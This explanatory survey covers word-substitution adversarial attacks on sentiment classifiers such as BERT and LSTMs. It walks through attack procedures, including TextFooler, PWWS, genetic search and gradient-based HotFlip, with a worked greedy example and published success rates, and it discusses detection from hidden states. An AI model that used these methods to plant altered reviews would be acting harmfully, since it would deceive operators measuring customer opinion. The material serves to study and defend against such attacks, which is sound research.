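# Word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers and their detection from internal states

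## Sentiment classifiers, their hidden layers and adversarial reviews

A sentiment classifier is a program that sorts text by the attitude it expresses. Research on film reviews mostly uses two classes, positive and negative. Companies run classifiers on large collections of reviews to find out what customers think without reading every one. The classifiers in common use are neural networks, which turn a text into long lists of numbers and use them to compute its class.

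An adversarial review is one that someone has altered to change a classifier's prediction in a way that should not change a human reader's judgment. One method is word substitution, which replaces a word with exactly one other word. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) includes an example based on a one-sentence review praising a film about two misfits. Among other changes, the attack replaced "story" with "conte", "chance" with "opportunities" and "magnificent" with "opulent", and the predicted label changed from positive to negative. The altered review is clumsy English, but few readers would mistake it for a negative review. The model that the attacker tries to mislead is called the victim classifier, and the intermediate numbers it computes may reveal the alteration.

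### From words to a verdict

Attacks often target BERT, a transformer network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). They first trained it on books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words, then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on labelled examples of a particular task. The last four words of the review above, "together they are magnificent", can serve as a complete review.

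The software first splits the text into subword tokens from the network's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word such as "misfits" may be split into two or three. The software also adds a classification token before the text and a separator token after it, so the network receives six tokens if the vocabulary contains all four words.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two BERT models. This vector is the sum of an embedding for the token itself, an embedding for its position in the sequence, and an embedding that shows whether it belongs to the first or second text in tasks with paired inputs. BERT learned embeddings for only 512 positions, so it cannot take a longer input. Each of the model's twelve layers recomputes every token's vector, called its hidden state, from the vectors of all the tokens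 to the left and right. The review is therefore a table of six times 768 numbers at each stage, and replacing "magnificent" with "opulent" can also change the hidden states of "together" and the marker at the front.

The marker matters because BERT's designers use its last hidden state as a summary of the whole text. Call this vector h. Fine-tuning for sentiment adds a matrix W with one row of 768 weights per class, and the probabilities are

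P = softmax(hWᵀ).

The two numbers in hWᵀ are the logits, the raw class scores. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the resulting probabilities are positive and add up to one. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If a review gets 2.0 for positive and −1.0 for negative, the difference is 3 and the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e⁻³), about 95%. If a substitution changes the logits to 0.3 and 0.5, that probability falls to about 45% and the predicted label becomes "negative".

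The vector that feeds this final step is called the penultimate layer. In many implementations a small extra layer first turns h into a "pooled" vector, so the term can refer to slightly different vectors depending on the software. Either way, the label depends only on the review's position along a single direction in a space of 768 dimensions, given by the difference between the two rows of W. To change the label, an attacker has to push the review across a boundary along that direction. Movement in the other 767 dimensions doesn't affect the label, so two reviews with the same probability of being positive can lie far apart. Detectors based on hidden states look for traces of an attack in those other dimensions. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, take their measurements from the penultimate layer, while Liu and colleagues,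 in one of their two methods, use the first token's hidden state at each of the twelve layers.

Older classifiers reach the last step by other routes. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, built the model now known as the word-CNN. It works on whole words, each with a vector of 300 numbers, and slides filters along the text. A filter is a set of weights that produces one number for each window of three, four or five neighbouring words:

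cᵢ = f(w · x + b),

where x is the window's word vectors laid end to end, w the weights, b a constant and f a non-linear function. From each filter the network keeps only the largest number found anywhere in the review. With a hundred filters for each of the three widths, the penultimate layer holds 300 numbers. A substitution affects only the windows that contain the new word, and it alters the verdict only if it changes one of the maxima.

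Kim's experiments also show that word vectors track sentiment only loosely. In the pretrained vectors he started with, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", because the two words appear in similar contexts. After training on film reviews, the nearest neighbour was "terrible". Words missing from the pretrained set were given random vectors, which stayed random in the variant that kept all word vectors fixed. An unusual synonym missing from the set would therefore give that network no information about its meaning.

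An LSTM, the other older type, reads the words in order and updates a running memory, so information from an early word has to persist through many later updates. Devlin, in *BERT*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as the article, contrasts this with the transformer, where distant context has "equal opportunity". Yoo and colleagues generated attacks on a word-CNN, an LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, which uses BERT's architecture with improved training. They ran their main detection experiments only on the two transformers, so their results don't show how well attacks can be detected from hidden states in the older networks.

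### What counts as an adversarial review

Yoo and colleagues give a definition that separates three requirements. Write J(x) for the label a human judge gives to the original review x, M(x) for the model's label, and x′ for the altered review. Then x′ is a successful adversarial example if

J(x) = M(x) ≠ M(x′), and Cᵢ(x, x′) = 1 for every i from 1 to c.

The first equality restricts the original reviews to those the model classifies correctly. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, BERT classified 23,226 of 25,000 test reviews correctly, so only these could serve as originals. The inequality requires the label to flip, so an attempt that only lowers the model's confidence does not count.

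Each Cᵢ is a constraint on the pair of texts and equals 1 when the two are indistinguishable in one particular respect. A typical constraint requires the texts' vectors, produced by a separate sentence-encoding model, to have a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) above some threshold. One widely used attack sets this threshold at 0.5.

The formula applies the human judge J only to the original review. It does not directly require J(x′) = J(x), meaning that a person would still give the altered review its original label. The constraints have to ensure this, and they are automatic substitutes for human judgement. An attack can therefore satisfy the formula with a review whose meaning has really changed. In that case the classifier made no mistake, and a detector that flags the review has caught something other than a classifier error.

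Researchers took the idea of adversarial examples from image recognition, where an attacker can shift many of a picture's thousands of pixel values by amounts too small for the eye to see. Words are discrete, and a point between the vectors for "magnificent" and "opulent" usually corresponds to no word. Readers can therefore see every edit, so "imperceptible" has the weaker meaning for text that a reader notices nothing suspicious and comes away with the same opinion of the film. Liu and colleagues know of only one earlier study that stays close to the original idea, by perturbing word embeddings directly. Most attacks instead change characters, words, phrases or whole sentences.

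Because words are discrete, the attacker also has to search through possible substitutions. If each word of a sixteen-word sentence can be left alone or replaced with any of ten others, the sentence has 11¹⁶ versions, or about 46 quadrillion, which is too many for an attacker to try.

### What the attacker can see

The search for replacement words depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each input vector would affect the class scores. This identifies the most important words, but the attacker must still find actual words that move the scores in the wanted direction. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the output. If the output includes probabilities, the attacker can test replacements and keep those that lower the probability of the correct class. An attacker who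 sees only the label learns nothing from most trials until the label changes.

Yoo and colleagues note that some attacks need hundreds of queries. One attack that they ran on long film reviews took up to 44 hours to produce 5,000 examples, or about half a minute each. This slows research but would hardly hinder someone who wants to plant a few dozen reviews. The operator of a public service might notice so many near-identical queries, but not if the attacker runs them on a private copy of the model.

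The classifier's operator has access to its parameters and hidden states, and normally to the training data too. A detector can use all of these even when the attacker sees only labels. This advantage shrinks against an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the detector and takes it into account.

### Flagging a review or classifying it correctly

One defence against these attacks is to make the classifier robust, so that it labels altered texts correctly. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers add altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. Liu and colleagues list several studies in which this helped and two in which it was of limited use. They also note that generating word-level attacks for training takes a lot of computation, because each one requires a search. Yoo and colleagues add that adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate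 on ordinary texts.

Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a check that flags suspicious reviews. This is easier than correcting the classifier's output, because the detector does not have to work out the correct label. Yoo and colleagues argue that flagging a review is also better than correcting its label for some purposes. When someone uses a classifier to measure customer opinion, for example, an attacker's text is no evidence of what customers think, whichever label it gets. They call the resulting policy "discard-rather-than-correct".

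Suppose that 600 of 1,000 genuine reviews of a film are favourable, and that someone plants 100 more that people would read as unfavourable but an unprotected classifier marks as positive. That classifier counts 700 of the 1,100 reviews as positive, or 64%. A perfectly robust classifier labels the planted reviews correctly and counts 600 of the 1,100 as positive, or 55%. To get the true figure of 60%, the operator has to discard the planted reviews.

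The argument depends on where the altered text came from. If an attacker has tampered with a real customer's review, discarding it loses an opinion that a robust classifier would have kept. The argument also does not apply to tasks in which every text needs an answer, such as routing complaints. Detectors also flag some honest reviews. This does little harm to an opinion survey as long as the false alarms fall evenly on favourable and unfavourable reviews, but if angry customers use unusual wording more often, the survey will overstate customer satisfaction. An operator can combine detection with robust classification by sending flagged texts to a second, more robust model, an arrangement that Yoo and colleagues mention with approval.

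### IMDB and SST-2

Most of the test material comes from two collections of film reviews. The first is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDB after the website it came from, with 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. Its description on Hugging Face, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, defines a negative review as one that gave the film at most 4 points out of 10 and a positive review as one that gave it at least 7. Each class makes up half of the reviews. No film has more than 30 reviews or appears in both the training and the test half, so a classifier gains nothing by memorising the names of characters or actors.

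The second, SST-2, comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) split 11,855 sentences from film reviews into 215,154 phrases and had three people rate each phrase. SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences and sorts the rest into two classes. Kim counts 9,613 sentences in it, 1,821 of them for testing.

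*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a widely used set of language tests, lists 67,000 training examples for SST-2. That is far more than the number of sentences in the treebank, so the total must include labelled phrases. GLUE does not release the labels of its test sets, so many researchers test on the validation examples instead, as *EmbBERT* (2025) does. SST-2 has only about 870 of these. Yoo and colleagues used both the validation and the test sentences, about 2,700 in all. Two results reported on SST-2 may therefore be based on quite different numbers of reviews.

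Both datasets leave out lukewarm reviews. These probably lie closer to the boundary between the classes, where a smaller change can flip the label and a detector may mistake an unaltered review for an attack. Success on either dataset is therefore weak evidence about lukewarm reviews.

IMDB and SST-2 differ mainly in review length. Yoo and colleagues report a median of 161 words for IMDB and 16 for SST-2. Liu and colleagues report a mean of 262 words for IMDB, which is higher than the median because a minority of very long reviews pulls the average up. They cut every review at 512 tokens to fit BERT's limit, so substitutions beyond that point have no effect on the classification.

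A long review gives an attacker more words to change but also contains more evidence to overturn. Altering a tenth of the words means about sixteen substitutions in the median IMDB review and one or two in the median SST-2 sentence. Socher and colleagues observed that even simple classifiers that ignore word order can do well on long documents by relying on a few strong words such as "awesome", whereas single sentences had proved much harder. In a single sentence, one such word may determine the classifier's prediction, and replacing it may be enough to change that prediction. But the same word probably determines a human reader's judgement too, so few substitutions are likely to fool only the classifier. When Yoo and colleagues ran an attack with a strict similarity requirement on SST-2, it succeeded on only about 80 of some 1,700 sentences, too few for their detection experiments.

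One odd word has a larger share in the summary vector of a sixteen-word sentence than in that of a review several hundred words long, which should make it easier to detect in the short sentence. But changing the classifier's label on a long review usually takes more odd words, and a long review also gives the detector more ordinary text to compare them with. Length can therefore help or hurt detection, and a detector that works on IMDB's long reviews may fail on SST-2's short sentences, or the reverse.

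## Building an adversarial review by replacing words

An early attack on film reviews replaced words without trying to keep the meaning. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked an LSTM whose dictionary held 10,000 words, each represented by a vector of 128 numbers. They had the model's parameters, so for any word in a review they could compute whether raising or lowering each number in its vector would weaken the current label. A vector shifted that way would rarely belong to a real word, so they searched the dictionary for the word whose vector differed from the original's in the pattern closest to those increases and decreases. They made the replacement and moved on to other words until the label changed.

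The attack flipped the label of all 2,000 reviews, changing about 9 of 71 words on average. But the network had been trained on these same reviews. It classified all of them correctly before the attack, compared with only 78% of new reviews, so the result is little evidence of how the attack would perform on unseen text. The altered reviews were also easy to spot. In the published example, "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". Later attacks differ mainly in requiring each new word to have a similar meaning to the old one.

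### The common procedure

Most of the later attacks follow the same steps:

1. Rank the review's words by how much each one contributes to the current label.
2. List candidate replacements for each word, from a thesaurus, a set of word vectors or a language model.
3. Discard candidates that break a constraint, such as a limit on the number of changes or a requirement to keep the part of speech.
4. Search the remaining candidates for a combination that flips the label.
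5. Stop when the label flips, or give up when the candidates or the allowed number of attempts run out.

Researchers can mostly vary these steps independently. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that builds every attack from four components: a goal, a transformation that proposes new words, a set of constraints and a search method. *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (Swenor and Kalita, 2022) counts 16 ready-made attacks, called recipes, in the library.

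The candidate lists determine the size of the search. If word i has a set Bᵢ of permitted replacements, the attacker can use one of them or keep the original, so the number of possible reviews is

(|B₁| + 1) × (|B₂| + 1) × … × (|Bₙ| + 1).

A review with twenty replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6²⁰ possible versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Trying them all at a thousand queries per second would take about 116,000 years. With the synonym lists that Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, the median IMDB review has 10³¹ versions. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats the task as a case of a general selection problem that is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that solves every instance. Attackers therefore settle for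 any combination that flips the label and try to find one with few queries.

### A greedy attack with made-up numbers

A greedy attack takes the best available change at each step and never goes back. The probabilities in the following example are invented.

A classifier assigns the review "The plot is dull and the ending feels weak" a 0.90 probability of being negative. The attacker deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier again. Without "dull" the probability falls to 0.62, and without "weak" it falls to 0.71. Deleting any other word leaves it above 0.86. A word's importance score is the drop in probability when it is deleted, so the top two words are "dull" at 0.28 and "weak" at 0.19.

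The attacker starts with "dull", whose listed synonyms are "tedious", "drab", "muted" and "bore". A part-of-speech filter removes "bore" because it is not an adjective. The probability of "negative" is 0.94 with "tedious", 0.81 with "drab" and 0.64 with "muted". All three are above 0.5, so the label doesn't change, and the attacker keeps "muted" because it gives the lowest probability.

The attacker replaces "weak" next. With "muted" in place, "feeble" gives 0.66, "frail" 0.57, "soft" 0.44 and "delicate" 0.39. Only "soft" and "delicate" flip the label. The attacker chooses "soft" because a separate sentence encoder places that version closer to the original. The finished review is "The plot is muted and the ending feels soft", which the classifier labels positive.

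The attack took 17 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and seven for the replacements. It changed two of the nine words, a perturbation rate of 22%, so this result would count as a failure under a 20% limit. Greedy search can also make unnecessary changes. If "soft" alone would have flipped the label, the change to "muted" was not needed, but the attacker never checks this. A reader may find the new review milder than the old one.

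### TextFooler and PWWS

The example follows TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs only the classifier's outputs, including the class probabilities. For a review X with the correct label Y, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

where F_Y is the score for Y. If the deletion alone flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the other class's score. With two probabilities that sum to one, this rise equals the fall in the first class, so the importance simply doubles. Such words move up the list. The deletions only serve to measure importance, and the finished review has as many words as the original.

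TextFooler skips stop words such as "the" and "when", then takes up to 50 synonyms for each remaining word from a set of "counter-fitted" vectors, which are word vectors adjusted to put synonyms close together and antonyms such as "good" and "bad" far apart. Each candidate must have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The whole altered text must also stay above a threshold of similarity to the original text, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors.

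Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking contributes by replacing the same share of words but choosing them at random. On short film reviews averaging 20 words, the full attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, while the random version only reduced it to 68.3%. Removing the sentence-similarity filter made the attack more effective but left the altered reviews less similar to the originals. BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell to 11.2% instead of 13.6%, and the attack had to change only 4.0% of the words instead of 6.1%.

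PWWS ("probability weighted word saliency") is another greedy attack, which Ren, Deng and colleagues published in 2019. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that groups words by meaning. As Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) explain in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, PWWS first finds, for each word, the synonym that most reduces the probability of the correct label. It then ranks these substitutions by combining that reduction with the word's saliency, a measure of how strongly the word influences the prediction.

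TextFooler ranks the words before it looks at any synonyms, so it may start by changing an important word whose synonyms have little effect. PWWS avoids this by including the effect of the best replacement in its ranking, but it has to test synonyms for every word before it makes any change. Liu, Lu and colleagues list no further constraints for PWWS, whereas TextFooler has several, so a higher success rate for PWWS may only be due to its having fewer constraints.

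### The genetic attack

The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) keeps 60 altered versions of the review at once and improves them over up to 20 rounds, rather than following one sequence of changes. It does not rank words by importance.

The basic operation picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms and excluding articles and prepositions. It finds up to eight neighbours of that word within a fixed distance in counter-fitted vectors, then keeps the four that a language model rates as most likely in context. Of these, it inserts the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

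The attack applies this operation to 60 copies of the original review to produce the first generation. If the best version flips the label, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps that version and creates 59 new ones. For each new version, it randomly picks two parents, favoring versions closer to flipping the label, and takes each word from one parent or the other at random. This mixing is simple because all versions have the same length, so their words line up. The attack then applies the operation once more to the result.

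In one published example, a negative review complained of "terrible" acting, a "terrible" plot and a "terrible" choice of actors. The attack changed the first two to "horrific" and the third to "horrifying", and also replaced "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier went from 78% confident that the review was negative to 60% confident that it was positive. "Horrific" is about as negative as "terrible", so the classifier had probably learned to rely on the specific word "terrible".

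Alzantot and colleagues compared this search with a greedy version that only repeated the basic operation, choosing words at random. Against an LSTM, the greedy version succeeded on 52% of reviews and changed 19% of the words, while the genetic search succeeded on 97% and changed 14.7%. Greedy search is not weak in general, since TextFooler, which is also greedy but ranks the words first, did at least as well as the genetic search against a similar network.

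Jia and colleagues point out that the original genetic attack can replace the same word several times, each time with a synonym of the latest replacement, so a review can drift from its original meaning. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, they found that synonym links connected 19,122 words into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore took all candidates from the original word's neighbours and allowed only one replacement per position. They also used a faster language model. The genetic recipe in TextAttack keeps most of the original settings, including the 20% limit on changed words, but forbids modifying a word more than once.

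### Using gradients

A white-box attacker can estimate the effect of a substitution without trying it. The standard method is HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues published in *HotFlip* (2017), mainly for changing single characters. *OutFlip* (2021) sets out the version for words. Each word of the review becomes a "one-hot" vector, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word present and 0 everywhere else. Replacing word a with word b at position i changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label, the replacement raises it by approximately

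∂L/∂xᵢ,b − ∂L/∂xᵢ,a.

A single backward pass through the network, the computation used in training to find gradients, gives all of these derivatives. For a review of 161 words and a vocabulary of 30,000, that provides estimates for about 4.8 million substitutions, whereas a black-box attacker would need a separate query for each.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line between the two words. Swapping a whole word is a large step, so the word with the best estimate may have little effect when the attacker tries it. The gradient also contains no information about meaning, so the attack needs a constraint to prevent results like those of Papernot and colleagues. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that the word-level version of HotFlip requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the old and new words. A second survey, *Towards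 a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), reports that HotFlip finds only a few successful examples with one or two changes under its strict constraints, and describes it as unsuitable for large experiments. Gradients reduce the computation needed for the search, but the attack can still fail when a word has no suitable synonym. Researchers still use the approach. *Breaking BERT* (2025), for example, applies a gradient attack to a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of tweets.

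### Replacements from a language model

Thesauruses and fixed word vectors list the same candidates for a word wherever it occurs. BERT was originally trained to fill in missing words, so it can generate candidates that depend on the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks part of the text and uses BERT to generate words for the gap. According to Swenor and Kalita, the attack selects the most important word and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to find the most similar replacement. BAE can also insert extra words, but only its replacement mode keeps the word count the same.

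In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) also take their candidate replacements from BERT and use them against classifiers fine-tuned from BERT and against other networks. They report that their attack succeeds more often and changes fewer words than earlier attacks. Garg and Ramakrishnan also report that their attack is stronger than earlier methods and produces more grammatical text.

A language model tends to suggest words that fit the context, but they may not keep the original word's meaning. For example, both "superb" and "dreadful" fit in "the acting was ___". A similarity filter is therefore more important for these substitutes than for ones from a thesaurus, though filters based on sentence encoders do not always separate opposites well.

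### How the search and the synonyms change the result

Liu, Lu and colleagues tested how much the search method matters by keeping the synonyms and constraints of five published attacks and replacing only the search. Their local search starts from the original review. At each step it tries every way to replace one more word, restore one original word or exchange one substitution for another, and makes whichever change helps most. Unlike a greedy attack, it can undo a poor early choice.

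Greedy search has a mathematical guarantee when substitutions have diminishing returns, meaning that each one helps less as the attacker changes more words. In a check of 100 texts from each of three datasets, only one of the 300 had this property. In the other texts, some substitutions are more effective together than their separate effects suggest, and greedy search can miss these combinations because it judges substitutions one at a time.

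The gains varied with the attack. On reviews of 10 to 100 words, using local search with TextFooler's synonyms raised the success rate against BERT from 79% to 93% on short film reviews, but needed 614 queries per review instead of 128. Against an LSTM on IMDB, local search raised the genetic attack's success rate from 95% to 99% and cut the queries from 2,257 to 665. An attacker who needs to limit queries might still prefer TextFooler's own search, but this comparison gives little reason to use the genetic search.

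One of their IMDB examples shows the differences in a single text. The reviewer, normally a Mel Gibson fan, complains of a "poor script" and a "pointless" story, though the acting "wasn't that bad". Local search with WordNet synonyms changed the label from negative to positive by replacing three of the 39 words (8%): "poor" with "short", "bad" with "tough" and "pointless" with "superfluous". PWWS's own search made the same three changes and also replaced "case" with "type" and "Mel" with "David".

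With counter-fitted vectors, the genetic attack changed eight words of the same review, and local search changed four. Both turned "just pointless" into a phrase beginning with "righteous", because "just" can also mean "fair" and the vectors hold only one entry per spelling, whatever the intended sense. Replacing "poor" with "short" is a similar error. The two words are synonyms when they mean "insufficient", but a short script is not usually a bad one.

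Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, took replacements from another source, the Chinese-English dictionary HowNet. It describes each word by its sememes, or basic units of meaning, and two words can replace each other if they have the same sememes. They searched with particle swarm optimisation, which, like the genetic attack, improves many versions at once. They also combined sememes with the genetic search. In one such comparison, the attack changed 5.3% of the words, against 7.6% and 9.8% with two other sources of replacements. More candidates can make it easier to flip the label with few changes, but they also include looser matches. In the Gibson review, for example, the sememe method replaced "poor" with "wrenching" in the description of the script.

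### Success rates

The best-known comparison uses an LSTM trained on IMDB. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler had a success rate of 99.7% and changed 5.1% of the words, compared with 97.0% and 14.7% for the genetic attack. The difference in the number of words changed is smaller than these percentages suggest, because Alzantot and colleagues limited reviews to 100 words, while those in TextFooler's test averaged 215. The genetic attack therefore changed at most about 15 words per review and TextFooler about 11.

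The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on IMDB before and during several attacks. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly, so its accuracy before their attack is 100%.

| Attack | Victim | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | LSTM | 100% | 3% | Alzantot and colleagues |
| TextFooler | LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | Jin and colleagues |
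| TextFooler | word-CNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | Jin and colleagues |
| TextFooler | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | Jin and colleagues |
| PWWS | LSTM | 83.1% | 1.6% | Mozes and colleagues |
| PWWS | RoBERTa | 93.4% | 41.0% | Mozes and colleagues |
| Genetic | RoBERTa | 93.4% | 47.7% | Mozes and colleagues |
| PWWS | BERT | 80% | 0% | Swenor and Kalita |
| TextFooler | BERT | 80% | 1% | Swenor and Kalita |
| BAE | BERT | 80% | 33% | Swenor and Kalita |
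| Faster genetic | BERT | 80% | 44% | Swenor and Kalita |

Accuracy under attack is calculated over all reviews, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack, so it does not directly give the attack's success rate. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, flipping about 85% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

The older networks failed almost completely, and the transformers held up better in most of these tests. Yet the results for a single attack vary widely. PWWS reduced RoBERTa to 41% accuracy in one experiment and BERT to 0% in another. The experiments differed in their victim models, implementations and samples. Mozes and colleagues attacked 2,000 reviews, while Swenor and Kalita attacked only 100. With 100 reviews, chance alone can move a figure such as 44% by about ten points in either direction. Swenor and Kalita's accuracy before the attack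 was also 80%, well below what BERT reached in Jin and colleagues' test.

Mozes and colleagues also tested two simple attacks on RoBERTa with IMDB reviews. Replacing randomly chosen words with random WordNet synonyms lowered accuracy only from 93.4% to 87.3%. When the attack still chose the words at random but picked the most damaging synonym for each, accuracy fell to 41.5%, practically the same as under PWWS. Most of the loss therefore comes from choosing synonyms that damage this particular classifier, and little comes from unusual synonyms alone.

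The order in which words were replaced mattered more on the short sentences of SST-2. RoBERTa's accuracy was 68.9% under the attack on randomly chosen words, 57.4% under PWWS and 40.8% under the genetic attack. A long review has many words whose replacement can mislead the classifier, so a poor choice of words weakens the attack less.

Because the attacks fit one classifier so closely, they transfer poorly to others. When Jin and colleagues tested BERT on IMDB reviews that had fooled their LSTM, it classified 88% of them correctly. On reviews made to fool BERT, the word-CNN was correct 84% of the time and the LSTM 85%. An attacker who prepares reviews on a private model therefore needs that model to closely match the target classifier, or most of the reviews will fail.

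Training can also make the victim harder to attack. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to their training data and saw no benefit on new reviews. When Jin and colleagues did something similar with BERT on short film reviews, its accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%. Jia and colleagues had far more success by computing limits on how much any permitted combination of synonyms can change the network's output, and training the network to keep the worst case small. Their word-CNN kept 75% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 8% after normal training. However, its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and the protection covers only substitutions from the chosen synonym lists.

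All the victim models in the table are designs from 2019 or earlier. None is a large language model prompted to name a review's sentiment, so the rates cannot be assumed to apply to one. TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT, and it used the class probabilities from each query, which a service that returns only a label does not supply. A large model's training data may also include a rare synonym such as "superfluous" often enough for the model to recognise the complaint, but other substitutions could still mislead it.

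## What keeping the sentence length fixed achieves and costs

TextFooler, PWWS and the genetic attack replace words but never add or remove any. This makes an altered review easy to compare with its original, but it rules out many natural rewordings. Keeping the word count the same also conceals the changes less well than one might expect.

### Counting changed positions

Let w₁, …, wₙ be the words of the original review and v₁, …, vₘ those of the altered one. The fixed-length constraint requires that m = n and that each vᵢ is either wᵢ itself or its replacement. The size of the attack is then

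H = the number of positions i at which vᵢ ≠ wᵢ,

which is known as the Hamming distance. The perturbation rate is H/n.

Some attacks also insert and delete words. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents CLARE, which uses a language model to replace a word, insert a word, or put a single word in place of two neighbours. A more general measure for such attacks is the Levenshtein or edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (Raina and Gales, 2022) limits attacks by a count of this kind. Replacing three words and adding three words at the end both count as three edits, so a limit on edits does not fix the length.

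Even when two texts have the same number of words, they can differ in more positions than there are edits between them. Deleting "truly" from "a truly dull film" and adding "indeed" at the end gives "a dull film indeed". That takes two edits, but the phrases differ in three of their four positions.

A dropped word can go unnoticed even in a published example. Liu and colleagues illustrate attacks with a film review about two misfits, which has 18 words in the original and 17 after the word-level attack. The word "misfits" is missing from the attacked version in both the preprint and the published paper, leaving "two who don't stands a opportunities". The genetic attack they cite for this example only replaces words, so the loss probably happened elsewhere. A preprocessing step may have dropped a word outside its vocabulary, or someone may have miscopied the sentence.

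The two versions differ by four replacements and one deletion, an edit distance of five. Comparing them position by position gives 12 differences in the first 17 places, because every word after the deletion has moved one place to the left. A program can detect this shift by splitting both texts into words in the same way, checking that the word counts match, and comparing the number of differing positions with the number of substitutions the attack recorded. The last check also catches a deletion and an insertion that together leave the word count unchanged.

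Whether the sentence length stays fixed depends on what the program counts as a word. "Don't" is one word if the program splits at spaces, but the NLTK toolkit, which Liu and colleagues used to measure review lengths, splits it into "do" and "n't". Thesauruses also contain phrases, such as "motion picture", which WordNet lists as a synonym of "film". An attack that uses WordNet has to skip these phrases to keep the word count fixed.

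### Clues that a fixed length removes

The most obvious clue to an attack is a change in word count. *AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that only inserts text. The attack parses each sentence to find phrases that can take a modifier, then uses a generative model to propose one, such as "whom I interviewed" after "most people". Successful attacks on BERT lengthened IMDB reviews from an average of 257.1 words to 290.7 (13%).

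The added length is obvious next to the original review, but a count of 291 words is little evidence of an attack on its own, because ordinary reviews differ in length by hundreds of words. A detector trained on many originals and their altered versions could still learn that longer reviews are slightly more likely to have been altered. Length is a stronger signal in short texts. On a task that compares pairs of sentences, the same attack raised the average length from 23.8 to 36.8 words.

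Word count also affects scores that look unrelated to length. As one baseline, Liu and colleagues scored each review with a language model by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Each extra word lowers the score, and even an ordinary word with a probability of 0.1 makes it ten times smaller. With a fixed word count, a review and its altered version have the same number of factors, but two unrelated reviews usually don't, and a detector that used only this score did no better than guessing.

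Inserting a word also shifts every later token, which changes those tokens' input vectors because BERT uses position embeddings. A detector given only the altered review cannot detect this shift. It matters more to a researcher who compares hidden states before and after an attack, because part of any difference comes from the new positions rather than the new words.

Insertions can also push text out of the classifier's input. Two of BERT's 512 positions hold markers, so 510 remain for the review. If an attack adds eight tokens to a 505-token review, the total is 513 and the last three are cut off. If those three contained the reviewer's verdict, the label might change regardless of which words were inserted.

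A fixed word count also matters to detectors or classifiers that average the vectors of all words. If the average of n vectors is m, replacing vector a with vector b changes it by

(b − a)/n,

while inserting b changes it by

(b − m)/(n + 1).

A substitution therefore leaves the weight of every other word unchanged, while an insertion slightly reduces the weight of every existing word. These formulas are exact for fixed word vectors, but in a transformer's later layers, either edit also changes the vectors of the surrounding words.

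TextFooler and BAE rank words by deleting them one at a time, so a log of their queries would show texts that are each one word shorter than the original. These deletions do not shorten the finished review.

### Where length still leaks

BERT reads subword tokens, so the number of tokens can change even when the number of words doesn't. One attack in the previous section replaced three words in a 39-word review by a Mel Gibson fan, including "pointless", which became "superfluous". Suppose BERT's vocabulary contains every word in both versions except "superfluous", which the tokenizer splits into "super", "fl" and "uous". Then the original has 39 tokens and the altered version has 41, not counting punctuation and special tokens.

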